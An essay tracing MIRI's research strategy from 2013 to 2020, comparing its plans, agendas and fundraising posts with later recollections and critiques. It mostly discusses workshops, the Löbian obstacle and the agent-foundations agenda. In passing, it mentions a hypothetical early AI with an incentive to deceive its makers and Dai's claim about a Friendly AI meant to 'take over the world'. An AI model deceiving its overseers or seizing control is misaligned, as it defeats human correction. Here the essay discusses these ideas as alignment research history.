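# MIRI's strategy from 2013 to 2020: the reasons it gave at the time and the reasons given later

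## MIRI, its strategy documents and the later accounts of them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California. In its end-of-2024 update, MIRI (2024) gave its mission as addressing the most serious hazards of smarter-than-human artificial intelligence. Between 2013 and 2020 it worked mainly on technical theory, much of it mathematics, and explained why in plans, research agendas and yearly updates. Since then, its staff, former staff and critics have also explained this choice, and their reasons do not always match what MIRI wrote at the time.

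Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. MIRI's older term was Friendly AI, which *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) defined as "a stably self-improving AI with humane values". This is narrower than alignment, because a system that carries out limited orders and has no view of its own about the good could be aligned without being a Friendly AI. MIRI wrote "Friendly AI" and never "alignment" in its strategy texts of 2013 and 2014. By 2018 "alignment" was its ordinary word, so describing the 2013 plan as "alignment research" replaces MIRI's original term with a later, broader one.

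### The organisation and its leaders

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In those circles, "singularity" meant the moment when self-improving machines far surpass human intelligence. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an independent chronology, the Institute gave its purpose in its tax filings for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Some time between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The Institute launched a programming language for AI, Flare, in 2001 and abandoned it two years later. In 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where the investor Peter Thiel became an important donor.

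By the end of the decade the Institute was running the Singularity Summit, training people in rationality, and doing research. The Summit was a yearly conference that began in 2006 and, according to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), drew about 1,000 people. The rationality training, aimed at better habits of reasoning and decision-making, had close ties to LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, where his long series of essays, the Sequences, found its readers.

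By April 2013, only research remained of the three activities. Rationality training had moved to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. Singularity University had acquired the Summit, though the Institute still helped to produce it. The Institute had also renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Luke Muehlhauser was executive director from 2011 to 2015, at first alongside Michael Vassar, who was president until 2012. Nate Soares succeeded Muehlhauser in mid-2015 and led MIRI until 2023, when he became president and Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, became chief executive. Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, was a senior researcher throughout, but had more influence than that title suggests. In 2013 MIRI credited him with having done more than anyone to develop the technical side of Friendly AI theory. When Soares wrote off a large research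 programme in 2020, he judged it by whether he and Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it. A difference between a text from 2014 and one from 2015 may be due to the change of director as easily as to a change of mind.

### The documents of the time

The 2011 plan predates the turn to mathematics and serves as the baseline. The Institute announced it on LessWrong in *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), where it thanked staff and volunteers, "especially Louie Helm and Luke Muehlhauser". The strategy post of April 2013 and *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) date from Muehlhauser's years as director. The 2014 plan is written in the first person, presumably by Muehlhauser. In it, MIRI promised an overview of its technical agenda to make it easier for potential researchers to engage. MIRI released the agenda the same year under the title *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence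 with Human Interests*.

Much of the record of Nate Soares's first years is in fundraising posts. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Soares (2018) referred back to his 2015 fundraiser posts and to a strategic update and a fundraiser post from 2017. Another fundraiser post dates from 2016. The last text of the period is MIRI's (2020) year-end update.

| Date | Document | Author | Intended reader |
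|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | Strategic plan | Singularity Institute staff and volunteers | The Institute's supporters |
| April 2013 | Strategy post | MIRI, under Muehlhauser | Mathematicians, donors and volunteers |
| June 2014 | Mid-year strategic plan | MIRI, under Muehlhauser | Donors and possible recruits |
| Second half of 2014 | Technical agenda | MIRI researchers | Potential researchers |
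| 2015 | Fundraiser posts | Soares | Donors |
| 2016 | Fundraiser post | MIRI, under Soares | Donors |
| 2017 | Strategic update | MIRI, under Soares | Supporters and donors |
| 2017 | Fundraiser post | MIRI, under Soares | Donors |
| November 2018 | Update on new research directions | Soares, with other staff | Software engineers whom MIRI hoped to hire, and supporters |
| December 2020 | Year-end update | MIRI, with a long statement by Soares | Donors |

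### The later accounts

A later account is an explanation written after the decision it explains, so the same text can be a later account of one decision and a document of the time for another. In November 2018 Soares announced in a post that MIRI would keep most of its results to itself, and the post is a document of the time for that decision. He also described in it the purpose of the research that MIRI had begun in 2014, and that part is a later account.

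MIRI's main retrospective on its own strategy is its mission and strategy update of January 2024. MIRI summarised the change in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), saying that it had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and had made public communication and policy its first priority.

Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) is the most direct challenge from outside MIRI. Dai is a long-standing LessWrong contributor who dates his objections to MIRI's plan to 2004. His post drew a long thread of comments from people who had worked at MIRI or spent years around it. Richard Ngo's *What just happened* (2026), a history of the past decade of AI alignment in which MIRI is one of several subjects, drew a similar thread. Some of the recollections by former staff and associates appear in these two threads, as replies to other people's claims. A smaller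 source is a comment under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, which its writer later corrected.

| Date | Account | Author | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Mission and strategy update | MIRI, under Bourgon | Supporters and people who follow AI risk |
| Late 2025 | *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* | Wei Dai, a critic of the plan since 2004 | LessWrong readers |
| Late 2025 | Comments on Dai's post | People who had worked at MIRI or close to it, and other readers | Dai and one another |
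| January 2026 | Correction to a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* | A commenter who had debated with MIRI staff | Readers of the fundraiser post |
| 2026 | *What just happened* | Ngo, who joined the AI company DeepMind in 2018 | People who work on alignment |
| 2026 | Comments on Ngo's essay | Dai, a former MIRI research associate and others | Ngo and one another |

### Where the evidence can mislead

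MIRI wrote its strategy posts for readers it wanted something from, including donors and mathematicians. In its June 2014 plan, MIRI said that it had "tested and validated" its new focus and that it was time to scale, then set a fundraising target of $1.7 million. The claim may well have been sincere, but an organisation asking for money has an incentive to leave out its doubts, and one appealing to mathematicians has an incentive to give the reasons they would like. The posts are better evidence where they go against MIRI's interest, most plainly in December 2020, when Soares said that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". There was also less fundraising pressure by then, since MIRI ran no formal fundraiser that winter or, as it noted in 2024, in any of the next four years.

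The posts are also short, so a reason missing from them could still have mattered in MIRI's discussions. MIRI reached its 2013 strategy after dozens of hours of planning between January and March, with advice from more than twenty outsiders, but published only a few pages, which opened with a warning that they were not a detailed plan. The public record became less complete from late 2018. MIRI cautioned in 2020 that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the later programme from its publications.

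In a footnote to the 2018 update, Soares called the post "an amalgam put together by a variety of MIRI staff". His byline meant that he endorsed the text, that many of its ideas came in large part from him, and that he had written "a decent number of the words". He added that bylines on the MIRI blog had meant roughly this "for a while now", so the same applies to some earlier posts, though he did not say how far back. An "I" in these texts is therefore good evidence of what the director was willing to sign, but weaker evidence of what he privately thought, and weaker still of what Yudkowsky or other staff thought. Dai similarly guessed in his comment thread that people at MIRI had different plans and motivations, and that Yudkowsky was the keenest to take part himself in building a world-altering AI.

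Old pages do not always keep their original wording. The organisation's site now carries the August 2011 announcement as MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), but the organisation did not take that name until 2012 at the earliest. The LessWrong copy still has "Singularity Institute". Someone evidently updated the name on the site later and added a note that the plan was obsolete. These edits are harmless, but a second copy is worth checking when the exact words matter.

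Later accounts are freer to be blunt, but they were written with knowledge of how things turned out. By January 2024 MIRI had lost hope in technical research as the main answer and had a new policy programme to justify, which made it easy to describe the research years as a step towards that programme. Dai also has a stake, since he was on the other side of the argument at the time. He opened his post by saying, half in jest, that he meant "to right the historical wrongs".

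Dai first wrote that MIRI's plan of around 2013 was for a Friendly AI that would "take over the world" and so reduce the risks to humanity's survival. After commenters objected, he took the post down for a time to look for evidence. He changed the wording to "a world-altering Friendly AI" and recorded the change in a footnote, where he added that what had been common knowledge on LessWrong twelve years earlier now took hard-to-find evidence to establish. Dai handled the correction well, but people who read the post in different weeks read different claims.

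The other weakness of the later accounts is that they rely on memory. The commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* had described Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger of MIRI from around 2016 to 2018. In January 2026 the commenter looked up the old comments, found that some important details in the description were wrong, and told readers to treat the recollections as "unreliable memory". Few people who reminisce in a comment thread check like this. In the thread under Dai's post, one participant dated a major change in MIRI's aims to "around 2016 (though I'm not confident in the date)", and another placed an early plan in 2004, give or take three years. Errors of that size can make a reason seem to come before a decision when it came after, or the reverse.

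People's memories also depend on when they arrived and whom they knew. One commenter on Dai's post had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade and did not recognise the plan Dai described, but allowed that it might have dated from before he knew them. Ngo wrote that he had not been close enough to the community in its early years to know how deliberately people courted the powerful. Some testimony is second-hand. Dai believes that MIRI still held to a version of its old plan in 2016, partly because of what Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, told him "some time after 2016". The former research associate in Ngo's thread gives first-hand evidence on a smaller matter. He joined hoping to do decision theory, the mathematics of choice, found less of it than he had wanted, and left the programme later that year.

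The comment threads do contain some better evidence, because participants looked up old texts to settle their disputes. One commenter transcribed a video, online since 2011, in which Yudkowsky discusses who would build a Friendly AI. The quotation counts as evidence from the time, whoever found it, although the commenter did not know when Yudkowsky had recorded the video. Another participant used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to generate a long history of MIRI's strategy. This history adds no independent testimony, and it takes part of its evidence from Dai's post and the comments on it.

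### Four verdicts

Comparing a text from the time with a later account can have four results, illustrated here with a hypothetical institute that moved from one town to another in 2010.

- A reason is constant if the people concerned gave it at the time and give it still, with about the same importance: in 2010 the institute wrote that it was moving for the cheap rent, and in 2020 its director says the same.
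- It has changed in weight if it appears in both places but has moved up or down: in 2010 the institute put rent first and the nearby university last, and in 2020 the director talks mostly about the university.
- It was added later if nothing from the time contains it and nothing from the time rules it out: in 2020 the director says that the institute also wanted to get away from a rival, whom no paper of 2010 mentions.
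- It is in conflict with the record if a text of the time contradicts it: in 2020 the director says that money played no part, although the letter of 2010 opens with the rent.

"Added later" means only that no text from the time supports the reason, so it rests on the word of whoever gives it now. The label is not an accusation, because MIRI published little of its deliberation, and a reason that first appears in 2018 or 2024 may have been in people's minds in 2013. A later account counts as a conflict only if it contradicts a text written in the years in question by someone in a position to know.

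## Why MIRI chose mathematics in 2013 and 2014

In April 2013, MIRI argued for mathematics by elimination. It sorted its research into three kinds and gave two of them low priority for the year. It then divided the third into two parts and set one aside, which left mathematics. The reasons it gave were mostly practical ones about what a small nonprofit could pay for, who would come to help, and how soon. Hardly any of them concerned whether mathematics would do more than other work to make AI safe.

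### The argument of April 2013

Expository research sets out ideas about AI risk that had existed only in conversation among experts or in old mailing lists. MIRI thought its own expository work had been very useful, since thousands of newcomers read the short explanations on its website. It doubted that more work of the kind it could easily fund would add much. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had a survey of proposals forthcoming, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was finishing *Superintelligence*.

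Strategic research is the study of how AI will develop and which interventions would help. MIRI valued good strategic research highly and planned for one of its researchers, Carl Shulman, to spend nearly all of 2013 on it. But it planned to spend only a minority of its research budget this way. Few people knew enough to contribute, and newcomers could not easily catch up because insiders had not written down most of their analysis. MIRI also believed it had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI research, because of Yudkowsky's head start and because its workshops had made it a hub for the subject.

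MIRI also cited academic "traction". Strategic research on AI crosses several disciplines, requires speculation, and depends on assumptions that many academics reject. A clearly stated mathematical problem avoids these difficulties. Any mathematician with the right background can understand it quickly and enjoy working on it, even without sharing MIRI's worries about the future. As evidence, MIRI pointed out that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had read and commented on a draft result within hours of it appearing on the blog.

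That left Friendly AI research, which MIRI divided into philosophy problems and mathematics problems. The philosophy problems were still too confusing for anyone to state clearly. MIRI's example was how to extrapolate human values, or work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. MIRI hoped that all of these would eventually become mathematics problems, as others had before. Claude Shannon had turned the vague idea of information into a quantity, and von Neumann and Morgenstern had done something similar for rational choice. More recently, Douglas Hofstadter had argued informally that two equally rational players should cooperate even in a game that rewards betrayal, since each knows that the other reasons the same way. Moshe Tennenholtz made this argument precise by letting the players be computer programs that can read each other's code.

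MIRI preferred mathematics to philosophy because good philosophical work is hard to buy and mathematics gains academic traction more easily. It had already used both reasons against strategic research, but this time it did not add its argument from comparative advantage. That argument would have been awkward, since two of the three examples of Friendly AI philosophy that MIRI listed were by Yudkowsky.

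The weak point is MIRI's hope that the problems that can be formalised today are pieces of the ones that cannot. Starting with mathematics makes sense if that is true, but otherwise MIRI had chosen its problems because they were easy to state. The precedents do not settle this, because they are all successes picked in hindsight, and MIRI named no case in which formalising early had led a field in the wrong direction. The post also did not mention machine learning.

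### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI's usual example of a crisp problem was the Löbian obstacle, which arises when an AI considers rewriting its own code or building a successor. Benja Fallenstein, then a researcher at Bristol University, explained it to Muehlhauser in MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). She used what she called a toy model, an AI that takes an action only if it can prove the action leads to a good outcome.

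T is the formal system in which the AI looks for its proofs. G(b) means "action b leads to a good outcome", and □P means "T proves P". The AI is considering a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T, and it looks for a proof that whatever the successor does will lead to a good outcome.

1. From the successor's code, the AI can prove that if the successor does b, then □G(b).
2. What it needs is that if the successor does b, then G(b).
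3. To get from the one to the other for actions it cannot foresee, it needs □G(b) → G(b) for every b. In words, whatever T proves to be good really is good.

The third step looks harmless, because the designers would not have given the AI a system they distrusted. Löb's theorem blocks it. The theorem holds for any formal system strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic:

*If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.*

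The proof is short given Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves □P → P, and add "not P" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove P. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "not P" to T produces a contradiction exactly when T proves P. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent, so T proves P.

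When P is G(b), T can prove the third step for an action only if it can already prove that the action is good. For the AI to trust its successor on every action, T would have to prove that every action is good, including the disastrous ones. The AI can therefore vouch only for actions it could have approved one at a time, but the point of building a smarter successor is that it will find plans its maker never considered.

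One way out is to give the successor a weaker system, since T can prove some weaker systems sound. Yudkowsky wrote in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that mathematical systems can prove the soundness only of weaker ones. Each generation then trusts less mathematics than the one before, which is a problem for a machine that is supposed to rewrite itself many times. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a paper of about 20,000 words on the problem for mathematicians, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents much like itself, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

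Muehlhauser asked Fallenstein why the obstacle should matter to real AI systems, which do not act on proofs. Fallenstein agreed that no realistic AI would prove its actions good, but thought the work still had a decent chance of being relevant. Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results about self-reference, along with Turing's halting problem and Tarski's theorem that a powerful formal language cannot define its own truth. Similar arguments show that simple ways of reasoning with probabilities also fail, so the difficulty was unlikely to disappear once probabilities were introduced.

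Fallenstein's other reason was that a self-modifying AI would require extremely high confidence. If an AI rewrites itself a billion times and must keep its goals with 99% probability, the chance of error at each rewrite can be no more than about one in 100 billion. Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, had suggested relaxing this requirement with a statistical tool, the martingale, which correlates the failures. Fallenstein agreed that this helped somewhat, but still saw no way to reach such confidence by experiment, because nobody can test how a superintelligence will behave after it has spread beyond the solar system. Formal proof was the only method known to give that much certainty.

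A critic in a LessWrong discussion thought that the argument failed once one imagined a concrete system, and that MIRI had oversold the probabilistic logic it had developed in response. Fallenstein conceded that she could not write down a real-world AI that ran into the obstacle, but added that she could not write down any other real-world AI either.

Later work supports part of each side's case. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. So probability did remove the narrow problem, contrary to Fallenstein's guess. But Armstrong offered no positive result about which agents do preserve their properties, and twelve years later Demski and colleagues were sketching basic ones. On the logical side, researchers found constructions that avoid both the Löbian obstacle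 and its mirror image, the procrastination paradox, in which an agent trusts its successors so readily that it puts off its goal forever. *Vingean Reflection*, a survey of open problems, reported that these constructions still did not satisfy people, and that nobody had explained clearly enough why. This is awkward for the argument of April 2013, because the problem was precise and people solved it as stated, but what they had wanted from a solution was still partly a matter of philosophy.

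### Muehlhauser's reasons and Yudkowsky's

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, MIRI's two leading figures, had different reasons for choosing mathematics, although the April post reads as the reasoning of a single organisation. In October 2013 they met Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem and that he did not expect it to start, so the mission was to "just go do it". Muehlhauser said that he had changed his mind at the start of 2013 for somewhat different reasons, more "spread out" than Yudkowsky's. He shared the worry that no one else would do the technical work, but his motives were "largely about other things".

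He had listed those other things on LessWrong earlier in the year, and one of them was talent. He argued that technical research was better than forecasting or philosophy at attracting "the literally-smartest young people in the world", and that some of them would later turn to strategy. In the long run, mathematics might therefore do more for strategy than strategic research would. His example was Paul Christiano, a silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who had written a paper on quantum money before he was twenty. Christiano first became interested because he found a puzzle about cryptographic boxes for AI stimulating. He then talked with Shulman for more than 200 hours and, in Muehlhauser's judgement, became one of the most useful strategists in the area.

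Muehlhauser also expected to learn things from the attempt that no one could learn by analysis alone, such as how much harder a Friendly AI is to build than an ordinary AGI, how much of the work outsiders can do, and how much of it can safely be public. He compared this to starting a company, where the founder does some analysis first but soon has to build the product to find out what works. And he thought other groups were now doing the strategic research and movement-building on which MIRI had spent most of its history.

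These are reasons to do technical work regardless of its direct value, and they do not fit well with Yudkowsky's reasons. He told Karnofsky that the community MIRI was gathering consisted more of people who do research than of people who would influence others. Muehlhauser wanted the same people to think about strategy too, and was getting workshop participants to join a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book. Steinhardt doubted the basis of the talent argument, since people have different skills and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best ones for this problem.

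Wei Dai raised a different objection in a long exchange with Muehlhauser on LessWrong in 2013. If MIRI wanted more strategists, he asked, why not hold workshops on strategy? He found strategic posts easy to write, and readers liked them, so he did not believe that such work was hard to buy. Muehlhauser answered that Yudkowsky and Shulman had worked out many of the arguments years before. He said he had tried many times to get those arguments written down, and that paying the two men more would not have made them write faster. Dai then pointed out that this seemed inconsistent with the April post, in which MIRI had doubted the value of further exposition. Muehlhauser agreed that the wording was wrong and changed it, adding the phrase about work "of the kind we can easily purchase."

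Muehlhauser answered two of Dai's other points less fully. When Dai asked what strategic information the workshops had produced, he replied, "Very little so far; we haven't been doing this for long." Dai also feared that people who came for the mathematics would end up making AI more capable, and asked how MIRI would stop them if it changed its mind. Muehlhauser passed on Yudkowsky's suggestion that the three of them discuss it when Dai came to town a few days later.

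### The workshops

MIRI relied mainly on research workshops. It modeled them on a one-week experiment with four people in November 2012, which produced what MIRI called a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, a probabilistic logic that can describe its own probabilities to within any margin of error, though not exactly. In April 2013 MIRI expected further workshops to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000 each. It preferred them to hiring because they were a quick and cheap way to learn how to produce this kind of research. Muehlhauser described what followed in the Friendly AI part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, which he published in February 2014.

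| Workshop | Length | Participants | Subject and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | One week | 4 | The probabilistic logic |
| April 2013 | Three weeks | 12, of whom 5 stayed throughout | Many problems at once; most progress on the probabilistic logic, cooperation between programs and the Löbian obstacle |
| July 2013 | One week | 8 | The Löbian obstacle and reasoners that do not know every consequence of their beliefs; less progress per day than in April |
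| September 2013 | One week | 11 | Decision theory; some progress on formalising it and new toy problems |
| November 2013, Oxford | One week | 11 | The July topics again; its results fed into December |
| December 2013 | One week | 13 | The same topics; seven technical reports |

Most of the workshops turned out larger than planned, and Muehlhauser gave no final figure for the cost. Altogether, 35 researchers took part in 2013. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, but only three held a university post at assistant professor or above, and almost all were under thirty. When MIRI asked first-time participants how happy they were to have come, their median answer was 8.5 out of 10.

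The workshops did attract people MIRI barely knew. Between June and December MIRI received 227 serious applications and judged 60 promising. Of those 60 applicants, 23 attended a workshop that year, and about half of the 23 had little or no previous contact with MIRI. The December workshop also gave some support to the hope that the Gowers story had raised. The mathematician John Baez, who like Gowers had discussed MIRI's first result online within hours, took part and wrote two posts about the workshop, as MIRI noted in *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

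### "Tested and validated"

Muehlhauser had three goals for the workshops and the accompanying descriptions of open problems: to find people to hire, to expose more researchers to the agenda, and to make progress on the problems. He considered the first a success. In April 2014 MIRI hired Fallenstein and Soares. Soares, who later became director, had taught himself much of the mathematics from textbooks on MIRI's reading list.

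The second goal had a mixed result. Many researchers had encountered the agenda, but less independent work followed than Muehlhauser had hoped. He now thought that people made more progress on Friendly AI when they saw it as Friendly AI research. Someone who treated the problems as mathematics for a journal, he thought, could work all day very close to the important question and produce nothing useful. By far the most original contributions had come from people who had Friendly AI explicitly in mind. This weakens the argument from traction, which had counted it as an advantage that mathematicians could work on the problems without sharing MIRI's concerns. Muehlhauser still held that a broad community could do much of the work without calling it Friendly AI research, and he had found earlier academic research related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described. But the most common complaint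 from the leading researchers he approached was that MIRI's work was not formal or clear enough for them to follow without great effort.

On the third goal, Muehlhauser had the impression that MIRI had made about as much public progress in 2013 as in all the years from 2000 to 2012. He called this good but not surprising, since MIRI had never before tried to produce such work in public. He also admitted that, counting unpublished research, Yudkowsky alone had achieved far more in the earlier period than MIRI and its workshops had in 2013. The number of papers may also overstate the year's progress, since seven of the ten technical reports were the December reports, which MIRI later described as uncommonly short.

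In June 2014 MIRI said its new focus had been tested and validated, and gave three reasons. It had made progress on many fronts and felt nowhere near running out of progress to make, so it concluded that the agenda was "highly tractable". Other organisations had succeeded at public outreach. MIRI had also heard that AI researchers were beginning to ask what the technical agenda was and what their students could do about it.

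MIRI was testing whether it could run a mathematical research programme at all, and the test could have failed. If nobody had applied, or the participants had produced no results, MIRI would have had good reason to reconsider, and it deserves credit for trying a cheap version first. Progress on the selected problems shows that they are tractable, but the April 2013 workshop was expressly meant to find the most tractable ones. Progress on them does not show that solving them makes AI safer, and MIRI had no way to measure that. The questions from AI researchers are evidence of demand for a technical agenda, though not necessarily a mathematical one.

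MIRI also ran no matching series of workshops on strategy or philosophy, so it could not learn whether $5,000 spent there would have achieved more. It had meant to be systematic about this. In the operations part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013), Muehlhauser wrote that he wanted numerical measures of progress and frequent experiments, but that MIRI had made little headway on either because administrative improvements had taken up the executives' time and he had set no deadlines. The verdict of June 2014 therefore rested on the judgement of people who had chosen the strategy. For most of his assessment, Muehlhauser defined Friendly AI research as whatever Yudkowsky thought it was.

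The strategic work that MIRI continued gives some indirect support to the claim that strategic research is hard to buy. Reviewing that work in the winter of 2013–14, Muehlhauser found that new evidence about the long-term future of AI took a great deal of effort to obtain. He thought it might take ten doctoral theses to get a "2:1 Bayesian update" on one important variable, enough to move someone from 50% confidence to about 67%. However, although the April post had given exposition the lowest priority, he concluded in the same review that explaining finished strategic work was worth more per hour than doing new work, because MIRI and its Oxford collaborators had an unusually large backlog.

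In its June 2014 plan, MIRI said it had learned that newcomers find it difficult to contribute at workshops, so workshops aimed at new results would from then on be mostly or only for "veterans". MIRI also planned to publish Yudkowsky's Sequences as a book, partly because the people who had contributed most had been influenced by reading them. The ideal recruit had changed since April 2013, from a mathematician who could pick up a problem quickly and need not care why MIRI posed it to someone who had followed the research for years and absorbed Yudkowsky's way of thinking.

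### The turn as MIRI described it in 2015

In March 2015, near the end of his time as director, Muehlhauser wrote in his review of 2014 that MIRI's "core goal" since early 2013 had been to help create a new field of research on the technical challenges of highly capable AI. He said MIRI had concentrated on its comparative advantage, defining open problems and making progress on them, while other organisations did outreach, built coalitions and talked to policymakers.

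| Reason | In 2013 | In March 2015 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative advantage | Central; it rests on Yudkowsky and the workshops | Central; it rests on a division of labour between organisations | Constant |
| Strategic and philosophical work is hard to buy | Central | Absent | Changed in weight |
| Crisp problems attract mathematicians who need not share MIRI's worries | Central | Absent; MIRI stresses teaching newcomers its agenda | Changed in weight |
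| Technical work attracts able people who may turn to strategy | In Muehlhauser's own explanations | Absent | Changed in weight |
| Some strategic lessons come only from trying to build | In Muehlhauser's own explanations | Absent | Changed in weight |
| Creating a research field | Not a stated goal in April | The core goal | Added later |

Comparative advantage is thus the only practical reason that remains in the 2015 account. Most of the reasons it leaves out had compared mathematics with the alternatives, and without them the choice no longer seems to have been close. Money also played a part that nobody could have cited in advance. A single donation of about $525,000 from the programmer Jed McCaleb in 2013 let the research programme "jump forward more quickly", in Muehlhauser's words, than he had planned. The accounts that people argue about today mostly omit cost and recruitment. In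 2018 Soares explained what the theory was for, in terms of what he called deconfusion, and Dai's 2025 explanation is about who would build the AI.

MIRI's aim of creating a field predates 2015. By February 2014 Muehlhauser was already describing MIRI's task as building both a research institute and a new field, and the workshops of 2013 served both. But in June 2014 MIRI wrote that it put recruiting for itself ahead of helping to create a field where the two conflicted sharply, so it is too strong to call the field its core goal throughout.

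## What the theory was meant to achieve

The practical case of April 2013 left open how a theorem would make a machine safer. MIRI addressed that question at the end of 2014 in its technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, where Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that designers need theory to know exactly what they are asking a machine to do. In 2018 Soares said that the point of the research was to become less confused. This may have been a new reason or a new name for the old one, depending on what MIRI had promised between 2014 and 2018.

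### The technical agenda

Soares and Fallenstein began with three challenges. Designers have to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, they have to specify good goals, and they have to keep the agent cooperative while they correct their own mistakes. Most of the problems that MIRI could already state concerned reliability. The agenda has four topics under this heading, "highly reliable agent designs":

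- Realistic world-models: how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent. The standard theory puts the learner outside the world, watching it through a channel.
- Decision theory: what makes an action the best one available. An agent that is a fixed program will do exactly one thing, and nobody has a satisfactory account of what "would have happened" if it had done another.
- Logical uncertainty: how to reason about facts that follow from what one knows, when one has not had time to work them out.
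- Vingean reflection: how to reason reliably about an agent more intelligent than oneself. The Löbian obstacle belongs here.

The other two topics were tolerance of human error and the learning of human values.

Soares and Fallenstein based their argument for theory on the limits of testing. In 2002, Bird and Layzell described a search program meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Running the search on a simulated board would not have revealed this. A system smarter than people would find stranger shortcuts, they argued, so good behaviour in tests would not be enough. Designers would also have to know precisely what problem the system was meant to solve, and why this system could be expected to solve it. Designers could answer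 the second question only once they had a system to examine, but Soares and Fallenstein thought theorists could start on the first at once.

Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed how a machine could, in principle, play perfectly. It would list every move, every reply and so on to the end of every possible game, then work backwards, counting a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. No computer can finish this calculation, but it defines perfect play, so programmers can ask how well a practical shortcut approximates it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of general intelligence that would likewise supply a standard for judging designs, though somebody would still have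 to produce the designs.

MIRI selected problems that were tractable, uncrowded, focused on alignment in particular, and unsafe to delegate to an early AI. An AI with poor vision could still do useful research on vision, but one with an incentive to deceive its makers could not be trusted to work out how to remove that incentive. MIRI considered program verification, the mathematical checking of software, crucial but left it out because many people were already working on it. The agenda therefore lists what a small group could add and is not a full plan for safe AI.

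Some readers thought that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI theory rather than alignment research. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that progress on these problems might help people build intelligent systems of any kind. But they argued that someone could reach superintelligence with poorly understood rules of thumb, though probably could not align the result that way. They therefore thought the theory would matter most to people who cared about alignment, and would make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design.

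The revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, replaces "drastically" with "markedly". The original held that theory must come first in safety-critical work, while the revision limits this claim to "certain theoretical insights" and adds that the problems might not be fully solvable. MIRI announced the better-known title in July 2016, along with the paper's forthcoming publication in an academic anthology. The authors may have become less confident or toned the text down for academic readers.

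### What Soares told newcomers

In November 2014, a few weeks before the agenda, MIRI (2014) published a research guide by Soares with reading recommendations for students. In it, he wrote that MIRI was looking for solutions that assume unlimited computing power. Nobody could run such solutions, but he hoped they would show which questions someone had to answer before specifying a Friendly AI.

In the comments on *MIRI research guide*, the LessWrong post that announced the guide, a reader who was writing AGI code as a hobby called MIRI's work irrelevant and without value. Soares replied that MIRI was looking for a formal description of friendly behaviour, not yet for workable designs. Without that description, he wrote, "friendliness" was "just this amorphous blob with good affect attached". He compared designs that could actually be built to the bullseye of a target, and said MIRI was still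 looking for the target.

He also said how to recognise success. Someone with a formal description of what "friendly" meant could write a brute-force program that would reliably benefit humanity if it ran on a computer with unlimited processing power. No such description existed for friendliness, but intelligence already had one in AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

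The hobbyist thought MIRI should work from both ends. In a search where each step offers *b* options and the goal is *k* steps away, searching from the start alone means examining about *b*^*k* paths, while searching from both ends until the two meet takes only about 2*b*^(*k*/2). The hobbyist worried that MIRI, by ignoring practical limits, might arrive at an ideal that no buildable machine comes near. Another commenter worried more specifically about MIRI's use of the von Neumann and Morgenstern framework, in which an agent whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising a numerical utility. If practical AI research showed this framework to be a bad way of looking at decisions, MIRI might never hear of it and keep using the framework.

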